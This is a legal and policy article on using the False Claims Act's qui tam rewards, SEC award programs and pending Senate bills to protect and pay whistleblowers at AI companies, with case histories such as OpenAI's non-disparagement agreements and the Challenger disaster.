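# The False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions as a Model for Rewarding AI Whistleblowers

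## How the False Claims Act pays people who sue for the government

The False Claims Act is an 1863 United States federal law that penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. Public officials enforce most laws against fraud, but private citizens can also enforce this one. A person who knows of a fraud may sue the company responsible in the government's name and keep part of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from the first words of a Latin phrase meaning "who sues for the king as well as for himself", and they call the person who brings it a relator.

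The False Claims Act has drawn interest as a model for AI because the companies that build the most capable AI systems know far more about the dangers of those systems, and about their own compliance with the law, than any regulator does. An employee who passes that knowledge on risks losing their salary, stock and future work in a small industry. A legal ban on retaliation compensates for some of that loss afterward, and a reward could cover more of it. The Act funds its rewards from penalties. A version for AI would likewise need a legal duty, a large penalty for breaking it, and someone with the power to sue for that penalty.

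### From Civil War contracts to the 1986 amendments

During the Civil War, contractors sold the Union army guns that misfired, sick horses and spoiled food, and the government had few people to investigate them. In March 1863 Congress made anyone who cheated the government in this way liable for twice its loss plus $2,000, and promised half of the recovery to any private person who sued and won. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jacob Howard of Michigan, described the idea to the Senate as "setting a rogue to catch a rogue". He expected accomplices to come forward and did not consider that a drawback.

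The half share lasted eighty years. Relators did not have to bring the government anything new, so people began copying federal criminal indictments into civil complaints and asking for half. In 1943 the Supreme Court allowed one such suit, over rigged bids for public electrical work around Pittsburgh. Later that year Congress restricted the suits and cut the reward, and few people sued under the new terms. Relators could no longer sue on information the government already had, even if they had supplied it themselves. Their share fell to at most 10 percent when the government took over the case and at most 25 percent when it did not, with no minimum.

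Scandals over defense contracts led Congress to revive the law in the 1980s. In 1985 Congress raised damages from double to triple for false claims on Defense Department contracts, according to the notes to title 31 of the U.S. Code, and a year later it extended triple damages to all false claims. The 1986 amendments, which Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa championed, also raised the penalty to between $5,000 and $10,000 for each false claim (inflation adjustments have since raised both figures) and set a minimum for the relator's share.

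They also added retaliation protection. It now covers employees, contractors and agents whom an employer fires, demotes, threatens or harasses for lawful efforts to stop a violation of the Act. These workers can sue within three years for reinstatement, twice their back pay with interest, and their legal costs. They can win a retaliation claim without earning a share of a recovery.

### What happens in a suit

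A company is liable under the False Claims Act only if it knowingly made a false claim for government money or knowingly kept back money it owed the government. The Act counts reckless disregard of the truth as knowing. Inflated bills are the plainest case, but the falsehood can concern something other than the amount billed. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) includes a $30 million settlement with two asphalt companies. The Justice Department alleged that for more than a decade they had skipped required tests on federally funded roads and sent in results copied from earlier submissions. IBM paid about $17 million, denying liability, over allegations that it had broken the anti-discrimination terms of its federal contracts. The same rule applies to an AI company that sells to federal agencies, but the Act does not cover a company that endangers the public without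 making a false claim on the Treasury.

The relator files a complaint under seal, which keeps it from the defendant and the public, and gives the Justice Department a copy along with substantially all the material evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, but judges can extend it for good cause, and it often lasts years. During that time the Department investigates and decides whether to intervene, meaning take over the suit. If it intervenes, it has primary responsibility for the case, and the relator remains a party with a smaller role. If it declines, the relator may continue alone and bear the costs, though the Department can still intervene later if it shows good cause.

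The government always keeps some control over the case. Over the relator's objection, it can have the case dismissed, or settle it if a judge finds the terms fair. In *Polansky* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government must intervene, at the outset or later, before it can seek dismissal, and that judges should grant its request in all but the most exceptional cases.

The government can end a whistleblower's suit even after first declining to join it, as it did with Brook Jackson's. In September 2020 Jackson joined Ventavia, a company running three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She repeatedly warned her supervisors about breaches of the trial's protocol and, after roughly two weeks, reported them to the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the same day. Her suit alleged that Pfizer had used manipulated data to win authorization for the vaccine and then government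 orders for it. The Justice Department at first declined to intervene. It later intervened to have the suit dismissed, arguing that the claims lacked merit, ran against public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for documents. On November 13, 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, where Judge Willett (2026) wrote that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

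Jackson's retaliation claim also failed. The trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged any activity that the Act protects, or that Ventavia knew of it, and the appeals court agreed. The Act protects workers' efforts to stop false claims, so a worker who warns of danger without tying it to fraud may not be protected.

Dismissals may become more common. In January 2026 Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official who oversees this litigation, said "(c)(2)(A) is back," announcing a renewed commitment to the provision that lets the government dismiss these suits, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(A) Dismissal Authority* (2026).

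If the suit succeeds, the defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government intervened, depending on how much the relator contributed, and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. The defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees. For example, if false invoices cost an agency $10 million, the tripled damages are $30 million, and the relator receives $4.5 million to $7.5 million with intervention or $7.5 million to $9 million without it, plus a share of the penalties. Most defendants settle, however, usually for less than triple the loss, which reduces the relator's payment.

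Penalties under the False Claims Act can exceed damages. In March 2025 a New Jersey judge ordered Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, to pay $360 million in tripled damages for improperly billed HIV drugs and a further $1.28 billion in penalties. Bloomberg Government's *Janssen Liability Increased to $1.6 Billion in Drug Fraud Suit* (2025) reports that the penalties were $8,000 for each of 159,574 false claims. A fixed penalty per violation can therefore produce a recovery large enough to share with whistleblowers even when the measurable loss is fairly small, which matters for any harm that is hard to measure in money. These cases can also take many years. The two relators sued in 2012, and Janssen's appeal was still pending in the fall of 2026.

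Several rules keep out people who add nothing:

- Once one relator has sued, nobody except the government may bring a related suit on the same facts. The second employee to come forward gets no share, however good the evidence.
- A relator may not sue over matters on which the government is already pursuing a civil case or penalty.
- A judge must dismiss a suit if federal hearings, federal reports or the news media have already disclosed substantially the same allegations. The exception is for an "original source", someone who told the government before the disclosure, or who has independent knowledge that materially adds to it and gave it to the government before suing. The government can also oppose the dismissal and so keep the suit alive.

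A relator who took part in the fraud can still receive a share of the recovery. A judge may reduce the share if the relator planned and initiated the fraud, but the relator loses it entirely only if convicted of a crime for their role.

### Record filings and the data miners

Recoveries and qui tam filings reached records in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports 1,297 new qui tam suits, up from 980 the year before. Of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments, more than $5.3 billion came from qui tam suits filed that year or earlier, and more than $5.7 billion concerned health care. Settlements and judgments since 1986 total more than $85 billion.

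The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* cautions that the record dollar total includes large judgments under appeal, such as the Janssen judgment, on which the government has yet to collect anything. Without Janssen, the total is about $5.2 billion, which is still far above the $2.9 billion of fiscal 2024 but below the best earlier year. Filings have continued to rise. Gibson Dunn reports that relators had brought more than 780 suits in fiscal 2026 by April, a pace that would break the filing record again.

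Many of the new relators behind those filings have never worked for the companies they sue. *AI Data Mining Is Changing FCA Enforcement* (Maxman and St. Julien, 2026) describes a growing class of "data miners" who use AI to search public data for statistical anomalies and often have no firsthand knowledge of the target. The Justice Department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* attributes much of the surge to them. The number of suits is therefore weak evidence of whether rewards persuade employees to speak. For AI companies, the effect on employees is what matters, because internal test results and security failures seldom appear in public billing records.

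Under the FOCUS initiative, which it announced on April 30, 2026, the Justice Department invites data miners to meet its fraud lawyers and explain why their signals reliably indicate fraud. The meetings are optional, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ Announces FCA Initiative for Data Miners*, but the Department will give priority to relators who have done careful work before filing and who know the rules of the programs they accuse companies of cheating. The Department's support can also help in court, because a suit built on public data is especially vulnerable to dismissal under the public-disclosure bar, and the government can oppose dismissal on that ground.

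Defense lawyers worry about the cases that the Department turns down. Douglas Baruch, a partner at Morgan Lewis, predicts in *With Data and AI, Whistleblowers Set Off an FCA Tidal Wave* that well-funded relators will carry on alone, and says that answering a case based only on data is "enormously expensive" for a company. He represents defendants, so he has an interest in saying this, but letting private people sue does have a drawback, because even a weak case that fails can be expensive to defend. Under the Act, a judge may make a relator who went on alone pay the winning defendant's legal fees, but only if the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass.

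### Whether a private person may sue for the government

Federal courts ordinarily hear only plaintiffs who have suffered an injury of their own, and a relator has usually lost nothing to the fraud. The Supreme Court resolved this difficulty in 2000, in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens*. Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for the Vermont agency, had accused it of overstating to the federal government the hours its staff spent on federally funded work. The prospect of a reward did not by itself entitle him to sue, the Court reasoned, because a person who has placed a bet on a lawsuit also gains from its outcome. What did entitle him was the government's own injury. Through the Act, the government assigns part of its claim for damages to the relator, and someone who receives a claim in this way may sue on it. (Stevens lost all the same, because the Court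 held that a relator cannot use the Act against a state.)

This reasoning fits fraud well because fraud gives the government a claim for damages that it can assign. It fits less well when something endangers the public but the Treasury loses no money. A qui tam law for AI safety would have to rest on another interest, such as the government's interest in having its laws obeyed, and defendants would surely contest that basis.

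*Stevens* also left open whether relators take over work that Article II of the Constitution reserves to the President and to officers appointed under it. Three clauses bear on this question. The Appointments Clause sets out how officers of the United States are appointed, the Vesting Clause gives the executive power to the President, and the Take Care Clause requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed. In *Polansky*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam under Article II, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him on that point.

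In 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a trial judge in Florida, acted on those doubts and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor. Zafirov had sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they gave Medicare false diagnosis codes to collect more money. Mizelle reasoned that a relator exercises significant federal authority and occupies a continuing position, an "office of relator" that exists whether or not anyone fills it. She concluded that Zafirov was therefore an officer of the United States whom nobody had properly appointed. No other court had struck down the qui tam provisions on constitutional grounds.

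The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed her on September 1, 2026. Judge Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, wrote for a unanimous panel that relators do not hold a continuing position. Their work ends with the case, their pay is a single sum that depends on winning, and nobody can succeed them. Branch compared them to a surgeon who examined pension applicants only when one appeared, and who the Supreme Court decided in 1879 was not an officer.

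The defendants' best precedent was *Morrison v. Olson*, in which the Supreme Court treated an independent counsel as an officer even though the counsel had only one matter to pursue. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the panel distinguished *Morrison* because a successor could take over the counsel's investigation and a permanent public appropriation paid for that investigation.

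The ruling is narrow. Because the panel found that relators hold no continuing position, it did not decide whether they exercise significant authority, and it sent the Vesting and Take Care arguments back to the trial court. King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Holds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Do Not Violate the Appointments Clause* (2026) notes that Justice Thomas's dissent centered on these same issues, namely whether relators wield executive power and whether the President can supervise them. The government's power to dismiss is likely to help relators on these questions, because it is harder to call a relator a rogue prosecutor when the Justice Department has more control over the suit. More control also makes the relator's reward less certain.

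The question is also pending in other appeals courts. Janssen raised it in the Third Circuit, which heard argument in March 2026 and then sent the parties to a mediator. In the Fifth Circuit, a Texas medical practice that lost a Medicare fraud trial is raising the same objections, and two of that court's judges have urged their colleagues to revisit a 2001 decision upholding qui tam. The Justice Department has intervened there to defend the law. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that the Supreme Court declined one chance to review the issue on May 18, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), published in October, still predicts that the Court will take it up eventually. Every appeals court to rule so far has upheld the qui tam provisions, so the Act is in no immediate danger, but a legislator who copied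 it for AI would be using a model that three sitting justices have questioned.

### Paying for the tip instead of the suit

Congress has another way to pay informants that avoids these objections. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it created an award program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The informant sends the SEC a tip, and the agency investigates, brings the case and collects the money. Because no private person sues for the United States, the program does not raise the questions of whether the informant is an officer or has standing.

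The SEC pays an informant 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when its case produces more than $1 million in sanctions. The informant must have voluntarily provided original information that led to the successful case. Original information means the informant's own facts or analysis that the agency did not already have. On sanctions of $30 million, as in the earlier example, an award would be $3 million to $9 million. Awards come from a fund that Congress created and that draws on sanctions, so they do not reduce what injured investors get back. An award also does not require a loss to the government, because the legal duty here is owed to investors.

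A tip to the SEC is cheaper and more discreet for the informant than a lawsuit. It requires no court complaint, and an informant who acts through a lawyer can stay anonymous to the public, and even to the SEC until an award is to be paid. A relator's name usually becomes public when the seal lifts. SEC rules also bar anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation is narrower than the False Claims Act's in one respect. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, it has covered only people who reported to the SEC before their employer punished them, while the False Claims Act can protect someone who tried to stop the fraud from inside the company.

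A person who files a qui tam suit, called a relator, has more control over the case than an informant who sends a tip to the SEC. If the Justice Department declines to take over the suit, the relator can still take it to trial unless the Department moves to dismiss it, and earns a larger share of any recovery than if the Department had taken over. An informant whose tip the SEC doesn't act on has no case to pursue and receives nothing.

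## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and the rewards open to AI employees

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement and wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

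Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign. He told the New York Times (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to forfeit all of it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the sum at nearly $2 million.

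OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first report, which Vox published on May 17. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Documents then leaked to Vox cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. On May 23 the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. That promise covered Kokotajlo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released most former employees from the ban on criticism, except those it had promised not to criticize in return.

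Press coverage caused this retreat, and the law did not change. Bullock and Arnold point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that any other AI company could still have proposed similar terms. A court might have refused to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even when it would fail in court.

### What the letter asked for

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signatories, all from OpenAI, were anonymous. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

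The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower protections do not solve the problem, the letter continues, "because they focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

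- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- It will support open criticism, and let employees take concerns about its technology to those bodies or to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
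- It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. (The signers accepted that employees should try the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists.)

The letter contains no request for a reward. Only the first request mentions employees' money, and it would let them keep what they had already earned, which excludes unvested equity. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over the dangers of AI in September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his equity would have vested.

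A reward could make up for a loss like Coxon's, but the signers' objection to whistleblower protections applies even more strongly to rewards. A legislature can forbid companies to punish people who report a lawful danger, but a reward paid out of a penalty requires somebody to have broken the law. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Kokotajlo's complaint was more specific. He said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Some colleagues believed this version contained OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 model, though Microsoft denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Even if Kokotajlo was right, the companies had set up the board voluntarily, and ignoring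 it carried no legal penalty.

### The complaint about waived awards

OpenAI's agreements themselves were a different matter, because they may have been illegal. In the summer of 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about them with the SEC. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to the agency's chair on July 1, which soon leaked to the Washington Post. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, lists four alleged violations:

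- The bans on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations of securities law.
- Employees had to give up the awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

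The complaint relied on the SEC rule against impeding reports. The rule covers any person, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, so it can apply to a private company like OpenAI. A waiver of awards still allows employees to speak but removes their financial incentive, and the SEC had penalized several companies for such waivers since 2016.

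The whistleblowers could have earned an award from this complaint, even though it concerned contracts rather than AI safety. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan's securities business had paid $18 million for breaking the same rule. At the SEC's award rates of 10 to 30 percent, a fine of that size would earn them $1.8 million to $5.4 million, at least as much as Kokotajlo had put at risk.

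No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. On August 1, 2024, Senator Grassley, who had championed the 1986 amendments to the False Claims Act, wrote to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how often employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The SEC has since given the rule a lower priority, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The agency paid whistleblowers only $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, far less than in earlier years.

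### When an AI contractor makes a false claim

The False Claims Act covers AI companies that sell to the government. Fina and Suzor report in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023. They expect most cases to involve contractors misrepresenting what a model can do, for example by inflating accuracy figures, concealing bias or providing weaker data security than the contract requires.

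Many of these cases would depend on a theory called false certification, in which a company misrepresents its compliance with a law, regulation or contract term. The false certification is express if the company falsely states that it has complied, and implied if it requests payment without disclosing a violation.

The Supreme Court accepted the implied version in 2016, in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager covered by Massachusetts Medicaid, died in 2009 after an adverse drug reaction and a seizure. She had received counseling for five years at a clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016). Her mother and stepfather sued as relators, alleging that the clinic had billed Medicaid for treatment by staff who lacked the qualifications and supervision the state required.

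The Court held that silence can make a claim false when the claim makes "specific representations about the goods or services provided" and the company knowingly hides its violation of a material requirement, as WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Upholds Implied Certification Liability, While Emphasizing Materiality Requirement* (2016) explains. Under the Court's "demanding" test, a requirement is material if violating it would tend to affect the government's decision to pay. Labeling a requirement a condition of payment does not settle whether it is material, and the government's full payment despite knowing about a violation is very strong evidence that it is not. Under this test, the federal appeals court in Boston let the family's suit proceed, according to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016). The Act could therefore cover a danger to patients,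 because the state had rules about who could treat them and had paid for treatment that was supposed to meet those rules.

The same could happen with an AI contract. Suppose the Defense Department buys a model to sort intelligence reports, and the contract says that each new version must pass a specified security test before the company can bill for it. The company knows the latest version failed, but certifies that it passed and sends an invoice. If the Department would have refused to pay had it known about the failure, the invoice is a false claim, and an engineer with the test records could bring a strong qui tam suit.

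Suppose another agency buys its staff subscriptions to the same company's chatbot, under terms that warn of errors and require no safety tests. An employee of the company learns that the model can help plan attacks on power stations. This may be a far greater danger than the failed security test, but the employee has no claim under the Act, because the company has told the agency nothing false in order to be paid and the agency has received what it ordered.

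Many real contracts will fall between these two. Fina and Suzor note that agencies knowingly accept some error when they buy AI, so a court may find even a false statement about accuracy immaterial. A company may also argue that it did not know about a flaw, since developers often cannot explain why a model produces a given output. An employee with internal test reports and messages may be able to show what the company knew, but those records are less useful for proving that the agency would have refused to pay.

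### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. On January 27, 1986, he and his colleagues urged NASA and their own managers not to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning, because cold weather could stop the seals in the boosters' joints from working. Thiokol's management at first recommended a delay, then reversed itself under pressure from NASA. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

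Boisjoly later brought a qui tam suit arguing that Thiokol made false claims by selling defective boosters, certifying that the launch was safe, and later collecting a $75 million bonus partly for its contributions to safety. The Justice Department declined to join the suit, and the US District Court for the District of Utah dismissed it before trial in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc.* (1988).

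The claim about the boosters lacked details of when and how Thiokol had made false claims. More seriously, Boisjoly himself said in his complaint that NASA knew about the defects. Thiokol had shared its test results and the damage it found after earlier flights, so the judge could not find that it had deceived the agency. The claim about the bonus failed for the same reason. The judge called the certification an engineering judgment, not a statement of fact that could be true or false. NASA had also pressed for it after hearing the engineers' concerns.

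The warnings that Boisjoly and his colleagues gave NASA thus helped to defeat his suit. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had never heard those concerns, but his claim still failed. The ruling came from one trial judge, before *Escobar*, and did not hold that every relator must show the government was ignorant. Boisjoly would probably have had trouble under *Escobar* too, since NASA kept paying for boosters that it knew had problems.

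Another employee's suit over dangerous equipment did succeed against ATK Launch Systems, the company that had taken over Thiokol's rocket business. ATK sold illumination flares to the military under a contract that included a pass-or-fail test. The flares had to survive a 10-foot drop without igniting. The Justice Department alleged that they could not, and that ATK knew this when it asked for payment. The company settled for $21 million in cash and about $16 million in repairs to the 76,000 unsafe flares still in the government's inventory.

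An AI developer's conclusion that a model is safe enough to release looks more like Thiokol's launch recommendation than like the drop test, because it rests on judgment. An employee who disagrees can offer a different judgment, but would find it much easier to challenge an invented test score.

### Lies to investors

An AI company employee who won an SEC award would usually have reported that the company misled investors. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that discovers its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, it releases the model with safeguards its employees think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents its test results. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. Because releasing a dangerous model would not by itself break securities law, an employee who wanted an SEC award would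 do best to report the misrepresentation, if it was important enough to affect investors' decisions.

Securities fraud law already applies to private companies when they sell shares, but the leading AI companies' moves toward public listings would give employees more to report. A listed company must regularly publish reports on its business and main risks, which employees can compare with what they see at work. Listing would also extend the protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to these employees. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) notes that the act can protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud or violations of SEC rules. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the act covers employees who have reported only to a supervisor.

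A listed company can still sell a dangerous product after telling investors the truth about it. AI industry leaders already say publicly that the technology could cause human extinction, so an employee would struggle to show that a company had hidden the general danger from its shareholders. The employee would need to report a more specific false statement, such as a claim in an annual report that a model had passed a security test it had failed.

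An employee who reported that an AI company had understated its model's dangers would be asking the SEC to pursue a kind of fraud that few of its past cases resemble. In March 2026, Debevoise counted only one AI-related fraud case under the agency's current chair, Paul Atkins, although the SEC lists AI among its priorities. In 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers that had made false statements exaggerating what their AI did for clients, according to Phillips & Cohen's *AI Whistleblowers*.

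## AI whistleblower laws and bills: protection for lab employees, payment for chip-smuggling tips

Two U.S. Senate bills in the Congress that ends in January 2027 would help whistleblowers in the AI industry. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people at AI companies who report lawbreaking or danger, but would not pay them. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would create an award program for tips about illegal exports, including the smuggling of AI chips to China. Both bills have Republican and Democratic sponsors.

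### Protection without a reward

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. It would forbid employers to punish current or former employees and contractors for reporting any of the following:

- A violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI.
- A failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
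- A lapse in security that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

The second item largely meets the objection in the "Right to Warn" letter that ordinary protections cover only illegal activity. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that, with a little work to get past its safeguards, the model gives extremely effective help with making bioweapons. The federal bill would probably protect a safety tester who told the government about this, whereas California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations, would do so only if the release broke some law.

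The bill protects employees even if they are wrong about the danger or the violation, as long as their belief is reasonable. They can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to act. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press or the public, which the letter's signers wanted protected as a last resort.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first have to file a complaint with the Labor Department within 90 days, under a procedure borrowed from an aviation safety law. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the company's decision, but not that it was the only reason. If the Department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

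An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. No contract can waive these rights, and a company cannot use an arbitration clause to keep the employee from seeking relief.

The bill contains no award, no fine and no fund. An employee can receive money only from the employer, as compensation for retaliation. An employee who suffers no retaliation receives nothing, even if their warning prevents a disaster.

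Even double back pay may only replace what an engineer at an AI company lost, because courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If back pay excludes unvested equity, an engineer who is out of work for a year would receive double the cash half, or about $557,000. If it includes that equity, they would receive about $1.1 million.

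In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues published suggested amendments to the bill for two nonprofits that support it, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The amendments would count equity as back pay and presume retaliation when a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report. They would also cover violations of state AI laws, outside researchers who test a company's models, and public disclosures when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. None of the amendments would pay whistleblowers an award.

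Their first suggestion is to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They read the bill as requiring a whistleblower to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, which would let the company defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The reasonable-belief standard should reduce this problem, because the employee would not have to prove that the response was actually inadequate. But "failure to appropriately respond" is new to federal whistleblower law, so nobody knows how judges would interpret it, and an employee deciding whether to speak would have to guess.

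Gitau and colleagues also propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1 percent of their worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the fine could be as much as $50 million, which is enough to share with a whistleblower, but they do not propose doing so. The fine would also punish the retaliation, not whatever the employee had reported.

### Payment for tips about illegal exports

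The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US export controls, including limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing our Chips Act to give BIS a whistleblower award program modeled on the SEC's. The Senate passed an amended version without opposition on May 20, 2026.

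An informant would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine that the government collects. If a distributor illegally shipped $100 million worth of chips to China, BIS could impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million. The informant would receive $20 million to $60 million if BIS imposed the maximum and collected all of it. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

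As in the SEC's program, the informant must volunteer original information and can stay anonymous until an award is to be paid. To qualify for an award, they must swear to the information under penalty of perjury. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, to open a formal investigation. It would then have to update the informant at least every 90 days. Foreigners can also receive awards, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad.

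The award is less certain than one from the SEC. Securities law requires the SEC to pay an informant who qualifies, but under this bill the Secretary "may" pay. If the Secretary does pay, the 10 percent minimum applies.

People who learn of a violation through compliance or internal audit work generally cannot receive an award, because finding violations is already their job. The bill makes exceptions for those who reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm, those who reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, and those who told a supervisor or a senior legal or compliance official at least 120 days earlier. The first exception resembles one in the SEC's rules and suits export control poorly, because smuggled chips mainly threaten national security.

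The bill's retaliation protection is stronger than the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's in one way and weaker in others. An employee could go straight to federal court, without waiting for the Labor Department, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. But the bill defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Secretary, so an employee fired after telling only their boss may have no protection. Dodd-Frank has the same weakness. The bill also lacks the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's ban on waivers and forced arbitration.

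An AI company employee could use this program only to report violations of export law, such as sending servers to a restricted country without a license. A report that the company's model is dangerous would not qualify.

### Erich Grunewald's case for the chip bill

Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, argues that BIS needs informants because neither it nor the exporters can fully see where chips end up. In June 2025, BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In BIS's largest known failure, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, enough chip components for more than a million AI processors. The US government learned of this only by accident, after an independent research firm took a Huawei chip apart.

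Employees of server makers, distributors and data centers are better placed to notice such things. They may also know what their managers knew, which matters because BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew about the violation. An anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people in 2025 over $390 million worth of AI servers, according to *Issue Brief* from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works.

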